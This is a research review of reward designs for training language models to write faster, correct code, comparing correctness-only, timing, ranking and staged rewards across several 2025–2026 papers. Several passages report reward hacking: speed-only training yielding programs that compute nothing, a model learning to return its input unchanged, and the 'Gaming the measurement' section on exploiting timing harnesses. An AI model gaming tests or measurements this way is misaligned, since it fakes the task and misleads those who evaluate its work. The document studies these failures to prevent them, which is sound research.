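Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, with a correctness-only reward. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the share of its programs that were correct rose from 49.2% to 54.8%, while the share that were both correct and faster than half of the human solutions went from 22.2% to 21.1%. Speed did not improve along with correctness. The run is not good evidence that such training makes code slower, though, because a fall of one point could be noise and the newly solved problems may be harder.

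### Building tests for a timing reward

The same group, whose first author also led BigO(Bench), began with CodeContests and its original tests. Correct human solutions in Python take 0.088 seconds per test on average, and 95% of runs finish within 0.145 seconds. Delays of a few tens of milliseconds can therefore make the faster of two programs look slower.

Chambon and colleagues built a dataset, DMC-Optim, from 12,275 CodeContests problems. A language model saw each problem with one correct human solution and wrote ten input generators that each produced 15 inputs. The researchers kept a generator's inputs only if at least two human solutions gave the same output for all 15. They did this once for extra correctness tests and once for large-input tests. They then removed tests, solutions and whole problems whose results contradicted each other, which left 2,723 problems.

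Even a clean problem is useless for a timing reward if all its correct solutions take about the same time. The researchers therefore required the human solutions' running times to have a spread of at least 30% of a typical time. At most 3.8% of problems met this requirement with the original tests, compared with 48.2% with the large-input tests. The final set has 1,302 problems, 1,000 for training and 302 for testing.

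Many of the "large-input" tests are still small. Only a third of the calls to each generator were for a large case, and the rest were for edge cases and ordinary samples. The median test has 928 characters of input and output combined, enough for a few hundred numbers. Few tests are heavy, and only 5% of runs take more than 1.3 seconds.

Measured speed depends on the machine as much as on the tests. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on the computers that were also training the model, a program's speed rank among the human solutions shifted by 41 percentage points on average, which could take it from the fastest third to the slowest. They then moved all timing to a separate group of processors that runs each program in isolation, and corrected for gradual changes in the timing service's speed. After that, a program's average rank varied by about three points between repeated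 measurements.

The evaluator scores programs using a human percentile threshold. It ranks each program against the human solutions on every large-input test, averages those ranks, and finds where the average would place the program among the humans. Under a top-50% threshold, a program counts only if it is correct and ranks in the faster half. The evaluator then calculates pass@k as usual, but counts programs that meet the threshold instead of all programs that pass.

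### Five rewards on the same problems

The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 training steps, as percentages of all sampled programs. The last column divides the top-50% score by the share of correct programs. For human solutions picked at random, this ratio would be about 50%.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in top 50% | Correct and in top 30% | Top-50% share of correct programs |
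|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 41% |
| Correctness only, with added correctness and large-input tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 44% |
| Raw duration, large-input tests | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 | 50% |
| Fixed limit of 0.5 seconds per test | 47.3 | 29.4 | 17.5 | 62% |
| Correct and in top 30% by average rank | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 68% |

Scores also vary between repeated runs of the same recipe. The researchers estimate that two single runs must differ by about two points in correctness or top-50% score for the difference to be significant.

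By that standard, the better tests improved both correctness and speed slightly, even though the reward still ignored speed among programs that passed. The raw-duration reward, which gives correct programs a higher reward for taking less time, was not clearly better than the reward that used those tests and ignored speed. Its top-50% score was only 1.1 points higher, and its correctness was 3.8 points lower. One likely reason is that running times differ in scale between problems. If good and poor solutions take 0.1 and 0.2 seconds on one problem and 2 and 4 seconds on another, the poor solution takes twice as long in both cases, but the gap in seconds is 20 times as large on the second problem. Ranking programs within each problem avoids this.

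The fixed limit came within two points of the ranking reward on the top-50% score, so it is hard to say which works better. A fixed limit has the practical advantage of not requiring a collection of timed human solutions, but it has to be set well. A two-second limit gave a top-50% score of only 22.1, hardly better than the added tests alone, because few programs took longer than two seconds.

Chambon and colleagues also tried a separate limit for each test, taken from human running times on that test. After 5,000 steps, correctness fell to between 31.0% and 35.5%, compared with 40.9% and 42.9% in two comparable runs. Meeting a tight limit on nearly every test is much harder than having a good average rank, because a few unlucky timings can make a fast program fail. Too many groups had no program that earned a reward, and training became so slow that they stopped these runs early.

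### Why adding speed to correctness went wrong

An obvious way to reward both correctness and speed is to add a score for each. If each is worth half a point, a program that immediately prints a wrong answer earns as much as a correct but slow one.

On a hard problem, a reward that gives credit for speed even when a program is wrong can reinforce wrong programs. If all 16 programs in a group are wrong but four are fast, those four get 0.5, the rest get 0, and the group's average is 0.125. The fast programs score above that average, so training makes them more likely. A correctness gate avoids this by giving every wrong program the lowest reward, however fast it is.

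The next table compares ways of combining the same two measurements, using the ranking from the last row of the table above. CWM is Meta's open coding model with 32 billion parameters. A dash means there is no result for that combination.

| How correctness and speed combine | Qwen 7B: correct | Qwen 7B: top 50% | CWM: correct | CWM: top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gate: full reward if correct and in top 30%, otherwise the lowest | 46.2 | 31.3 | 70.2 | 50.4 |
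| Two gates: lowest if wrong, more if correct, most if also in top 30% | 47.6 | 29.8 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Correctness gate, then a continuous speed score | 47.6 | 24.3 | – | – |
| Sum, with speed as yes or no | 35.8 | 25.4 | 68.3 | 49.9 |
| Sum, with speed in several levels | 39.5 | 25.4 | 69.4 | 48.1 |
| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |

When the researchers replaced the ranking with a rule based on two-second tests, Qwen reached 39.1% and 42.2% correct with the two additive rewards. All four additive runs ended between 35.8% and 42.2% correct, below the 46.9% from the correctness-only reward with the same tests.

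The damage was much smaller for CWM, probably because it solves more problems. If 10 of 16 programs are correct and fast, four are wrong but fast, and two are wrong and slow, the average reward is 0.75. The wrong but fast programs earn 0.5, below the average, so training discourages them. An additive reward is most dangerous when correct programs are rare, as they are for a weak model or on hard problems.

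All the speed-only runs ended with no correct programs, probably because a program that stops without computing anything is faster than every real solution.

The continuous reward has a correctness gate, yet its top-50% score was seven points below the strictest reward's. Chambon and colleagues attribute the gap to timing noise. Every small error in a measured rank changes a continuous reward, whereas with a threshold at 30%, a three-point error can change the reward only for programs that rank between about 27% and 33%.

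The size of the speed incentive probably matters too. In the continuous version, wrong programs earned −1 and correct ones between 0 and 1. When the researchers narrowed the range for correct programs to 0.33–1 and then to 0.5–1, less of the reward depended on speed, and the top-50% score fell from 24.3 to 21.9 and then to 21.4. The one-gate reward has the strongest speed incentive, because a correct program outside the top 30% earns no more than a wrong one.

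That reward treats slow code as a failure, which is debatable in an evaluation when the task states no time limit. In training, the rule should be judged by whether it leads to better programs, and here the harsh rule reduced correctness only slightly.

### Groups that give no signal

The harsh rule creates its own problem because many groups contain no program that meets it. Early in one of the 7B runs, all programs had the same reward in 40% to 50% of the groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups.

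Over the whole of training, 25% of Qwen 2.5 7B's batches were skipped under the correctness-only reward and about 32% under the top-30% reward. For CWM, the top-30% reward reduced the skipped share by a tenth. A strong model often writes 16 correct programs for an easy problem. A correctness-only reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. If only some of the 16 are in the top 30%, their scores differ and the model can learn from them.

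The researchers sampled more programs per problem, which makes it more likely that one succeeds, and used larger batches to average out noise. Larger batches alone raised some top-30% scores by up to 60%.

Chambon and colleagues also changed how GRPO scales rewards, by leaving out a division. The standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 16 correct programs are equally fast, but timing noise gives them continuous rewards between 0.49 and 0.51. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes this noise count as much as real differences in speed. Chambon and colleagues also discarded programs more than 30 training steps old, because the timing service might have been faster or slower when it ran them.

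Each full training run occupies many computers, so the researchers first tested candidate rewards in simulation. They took human solutions of known speed, added realistic timing noise, and checked whether better solutions earned higher rewards. For Qwen 2.5 7B, rewards that ranked the solutions more accurately in simulation also tended to give better top-30% scores in real training.

### Larger models and unfamiliar problems

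The gains in speed carried over to larger models. To test whether they also held on other problems, Chambon and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems with much shorter tests. For each problem, they took 20 programs from the speed-trained model and 20 from the model trained with the ordinary correctness-only reward, then compared the speed of the median passing program from each set. The last column gives the share of these comparisons, excluding ties, in which the row's model was faster.

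| Model and reward | DMC-Optim: correct | DMC-Optim: top 50% | LiveCodeBench: correct | LiveCodeBench: faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, correctness only | 54.8 | 21.1 | 52.7 | – |
| with added tests | 60.0 | 28.7 | 51.9 | 72.5% |
| with top-30% ranking | 55.7 | 39.6 | 49.1 | 72.9% |
| CWM 32B, correctness only | 69.8 | 30.7 | 56.4 | – |
| with added tests | 71.5 | 35.6 | 55.2 | 69.3% |
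| with top-30% ranking | 70.2 | 50.4 | 53.9 | 82.9% |

Chambon and colleagues conclude that the speed reward preserves correctness, which holds when compared with the original correctness-only training. But for Qwen 2.5 32B, the added tests alone raised correctness to 60.0%, and the ranking reward lost most of that gain. The two-second rule did worse, at 48.2%. A version with two gates and several speed levels kept correctness at 59.3% and still reached 37.6% in the top half, so the milder reward looks like the better trade-off for this model.

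On LiveCodeBench, the ranking reward sped up CWM's code more than the added tests did, but the two methods did equally well for Qwen 2.5 32B. Better tests can therefore produce much of the speed gain on unfamiliar problems without a speed term in the reward.

Correctness on LiveCodeBench fell for all three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, which went from 44.2% to 40.6%. CWM's loss was mostly on hard problems, where its score went from 29.8% to 25.8%. The added tests alone lowered that score to 26.9%, so the speed reward accounts for only part of the drop. With ten attempts per problem, CWM solved 65.6% of the benchmark after speed training and 66.3% after correctness-only training, so it could still solve nearly as many problems but did so less consistently. The evaluation set no time limit, so faster code could not raise a model's score.

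### What made the programs faster

Chambon and colleagues tested whether the gains came from better algorithms by comparing the fastest of 20 programs from the speed-trained CWM with the fastest of 20 from the version trained only on correctness. The two programs differed in speed on 224 problems, and the speed-trained model's program was faster on 200 of them.

A language model then read each pair and classified the difference. The researchers used its classifications for 174 pairs where it had identified the faster program at least three times in ten. In 47% of these, the speed-trained program was faster because it read input or wrote output more quickly. In another 34%, the gain came from constant-factor changes, such as tighter loops or stopping earlier. In only 13% did the program's running time grow more slowly with input size.

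In 22% of classified pairs, the fastest human solution beat the correctness-only model's program and had a running time that grew more slowly with input size. The humans had an advantage because the test problems have 160 correct human solutions on average, while the model had 20 attempts. The fastest human solution also beat the speed-trained model's best program on 67% of the problems where their speeds differed.

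These percentages depend on a weak judge, which identified the faster program only 68% of the time. The 50 pairs it could not classify may include more of the subtle algorithmic changes, since faster input reading is easy to spot. The researchers checked the growth-rate labels for the two versions of CWM by hand and agreed with 94.8% of them.

The reward does little to favour better algorithms. If most human solutions to a problem use the same algorithm, a program can beat many of them just by reading the input faster. Running times can also have a spread of 0.3 even if they all grow at the same rate with input size. To favour better algorithms, a reward would need to measure growth directly or use inputs on which no constant-factor speedup could make up for a worse growth rate.

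### Rewarding improvement on an earlier program

Other designs measure speed against a single program instead of a population of human solutions. Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to rewrite a program repeatedly, with the measured performance of the latest version in its prompt. (The same group built Mercury.) Their reward is a sum:

reward = a × format + b × correctness + c × tanh((old − new) / old),

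where "old" and "new" are the running times before and after the rewrite, or the corresponding figures for memory or for the two combined. The function tanh keeps the last term between −1 and 1. The weights a, b and c set the importance of each part. Correctness counts 1 for repairing a failing program, 0.5 for keeping a passing one correct, −0.5 for leaving a failing one wrong and −1 for breaking a passing one.

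This sum can also score fast wrong code above slower correct code. Suppose the weights are equal and the harness records the true running time of wrong programs. A rewrite that breaks a passing program but finishes almost instantly scores −1 + 0.76 = −0.24, leaving out the format term. A correct rewrite that takes twice as long as before scores 0.5 − 0.76 = −0.26.

Du and colleagues tested the model on 300 problems and compared its final programs with human solutions. Their dataset has an average of 107 human solutions per problem. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

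| Result | Untrained model | Trained model after eight rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than every human solution | 2 | 24 |
| Within the human range | 81 | 139 |
| Slower than every human solution | 1 | 22 |
| Failed a test | 216 | 115 |

The share of programs slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%. Part of the increase may come from the trained model solving over a hundred more problems, since harder problems leave more room for slow code. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because a larger untrained model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, solved 182 problems to the trained model's 185, and only two of its programs were slower than every human solution.

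Du and colleagues attribute the slow programs to the model's wider exploration. The choice of baseline may contribute, because a rewrite that cuts a very slow program's time by a third earns a speed reward even if it is still slower than every human solution. The cause remains uncertain without a run that used the same rewriting procedure but rewarded only correctness.

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, use two fixed points for each task, a plain baseline program and an expert's faster one. For a correct program, the main part of the reward is the fraction of the gap between them that it closes:

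gap closed = (baseline time − program's time) / (baseline time − expert's time),

limited to between 0 and 1. Beating the baseline adds 0.16, and matching the expert adds another 0.10. A correct program always earns at least 0.15. Wrong programs earn less, in steps: −0.05 if the answer contains no usable code, 0 if the code doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives a wrong answer.

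If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2, a correct program that takes 4 seconds closes three quarters of the gap and earns 0.91. A correct program that takes 12 seconds earns 0.15, which is more than any wrong program earns. Wrong programs earn different rewards below that level, which addresses the problem of empty groups because a group of 16 failures can still contain better and worse ones.

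The formula puts tasks with different running times on the same scale, but timing errors change the score more when the two fixed points are close. An error of half a second changes the score by about 0.06 in this example, but would change it by 0.5 if the expert took nine seconds. Jing and colleagues timed each program only once during training.

Qwen3-32B was trained on 1,413 tasks in six languages and tested on 306 others. All figures below are percentages, and the last column is a share of the correct programs.

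| Reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | As fast as expert | Correct programs no faster than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 26.5 |
| Correctness only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 16.3 | 36.6 |
| Running time only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| Staged reward | 54.6 | 46.4 | 25.8 | 15.0 |

After correctness-only training, 56 of 153 correct programs (36.6%) were no faster than the baseline, compared with 25 of 167 (15.0%) after training with the staged reward. That difference is too large for the choice of test tasks to explain. The share also rose from 26.5% before training to 36.6% after correctness-only training, but this is weaker evidence because the untrained model solved only 34 tasks.

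The small lead in correctness, 54.6% against 50.0%, is also doubtful. Correctness fell to 39.9% without the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert, and to 40.5% without the 0.16 bonus. It's hard to see why such small speed bonuses would affect correctness so much, and differences between training runs may explain much of the change. Jing and colleagues say their results can't establish that every part of the reward is necessary.

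Getting an expert's program for every task is expensive, so the paper also tests GPT-5.4's programs as the faster fixed point. Correctness was 50.3%, and 14.9% of the correct programs were no faster than the baseline, so a strong model's code can serve as the reference. On EffiBench-X, the model trained with expert references wrote programs that were 3.9% faster on average than the untrained model's, and it won 57.9% of the comparisons. The paper doesn't establish that this gain is statistically significant.

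### When copying the input is the safest choice

A speed reward can still have a bad shortcut even when timing is perfectly repeatable and programs must be correct to earn it. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to speed up C++ programs from PIE. They measured speed in the gem5 simulator, which removes timing noise. A correct program earned a reward equal to its speedup over the input program, and a wrong one earned 0.

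A model that returns the input unchanged is always correct and earns a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. At those rates, the correct and faster attempts would have to run more than 36 times as fast as the input, on average, for the model's attempts to earn as much as copying.

Under GRPO and a similar method called RLOO, the model learned to copy. More than 98% of its programs were correct, so the training would look very successful if judged by correctness alone, but the average reward settled just below 1. On new problems, even the best of 1,024 attempts had an average speedup of only 0.98 with GRPO and 0.96 with RLOO.

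Ramasubramanian and colleagues propose TailRL, which gives more weight to rare high rewards. For every reward level, it divides one unit of credit equally among the programs that exceed that level. Suppose 12 of 16 programs are wrong, three are copies with a reward of 1, and one is a rewrite with a speedup of 3. Four programs share the credit up to level 1, so each gets 0.25. The rewrite alone gets the 2 units of credit between levels 1 and 3, which brings its total to 2.25. The rewrite now counts nine times as much as a copy instead of three times.

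Subtracting the group's average makes the difference even larger. The three copies together receive 42% of the encouragement in this group with ordinary rewards, but 8% with TailRL.

With TailRL, the average reward during training rose to 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the input. Copying the input was therefore a poor choice even for maximizing average reward, and the ordinary methods had settled on it before the model became good at rewriting. TailRL's single attempts were correct less often, and finding the best of 1,024 programs requires testing all of them. The method suits a user who can test many attempts better than one who needs the first program to work.

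A model that writes programs from scratch has no input to copy, but it can still play safe by using a simple, slow method that is almost certain to be right. A threshold that slow programs don't meet, like the top-30% rule, removes the reward for doing this. However, such a threshold would be hard to use from the start with this small model. If 2.1% of attempts are faster than the input, a group of 16 contains at least one faster program only about 29% of the time.

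### Gaming the measurement

A speed reward also reinforces anything that shortens the measured time, even when the program doesn't compute its answer more efficiently. A model may learn to exploit a weakness in how the harness measures time, or patterns in the tests that would not hold in real use. Timing noise has a related effect, because a program that runs faster by chance gets the same reward as one that is consistently faster.

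General precautions include keeping the clock and the expected answers where the program can't access them, checking the output of every timed run, and varying the inputs. People also need to inspect suspiciously fast programs, as Rua and colleagues did in PerfArena.

Rewarding speed can also have side effects that involve no trickery. The models that Chambon and colleagues trained for speed tended to leave out class wrappers and other structure that adds a little running time but that other software may need to call the code. The models received no reward for including this structure. A model meant for everyday programming would need to be trained with tests that check the code's required interface as well as its output.

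### The cost of running large tests

In DMC-Optim, the 7B model trains for 10,000 steps, each using about 48 programs. If each program runs 122 large-input tests (the average for the test problems) at the human average of 0.33 seconds each, the tests take about 5,400 processor-hours in total. The training itself uses 64 graphics processors for about a day.

The tests can run on CPUs while the GPUs do other work, so the delay is smaller than this total suggests. Chambon and colleagues report that training with the added tests took about 25% longer than with the original ones. With those tests in place, the top-30% reward changed the training time by less than 5%, because ranking the recorded times takes very little computation. In Jing and colleagues' experiments, training took 597 GPU-hours with the staged reward and 553 with the correctness-only reward.

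Training steps are slower with the speed reward, so Chambon and colleagues tested whether correctness-only training would do as well in the same amount of time. They stopped the top-30% run for Qwen 2.5 7B after 7,000 steps, which took about as long as 10,000 steps of correctness-only training. The two models wrote correct programs about equally often, but 17.6% of the speed-trained model's programs were both correct and in the top 30%, compared with 7.7% for the correctness-only model.
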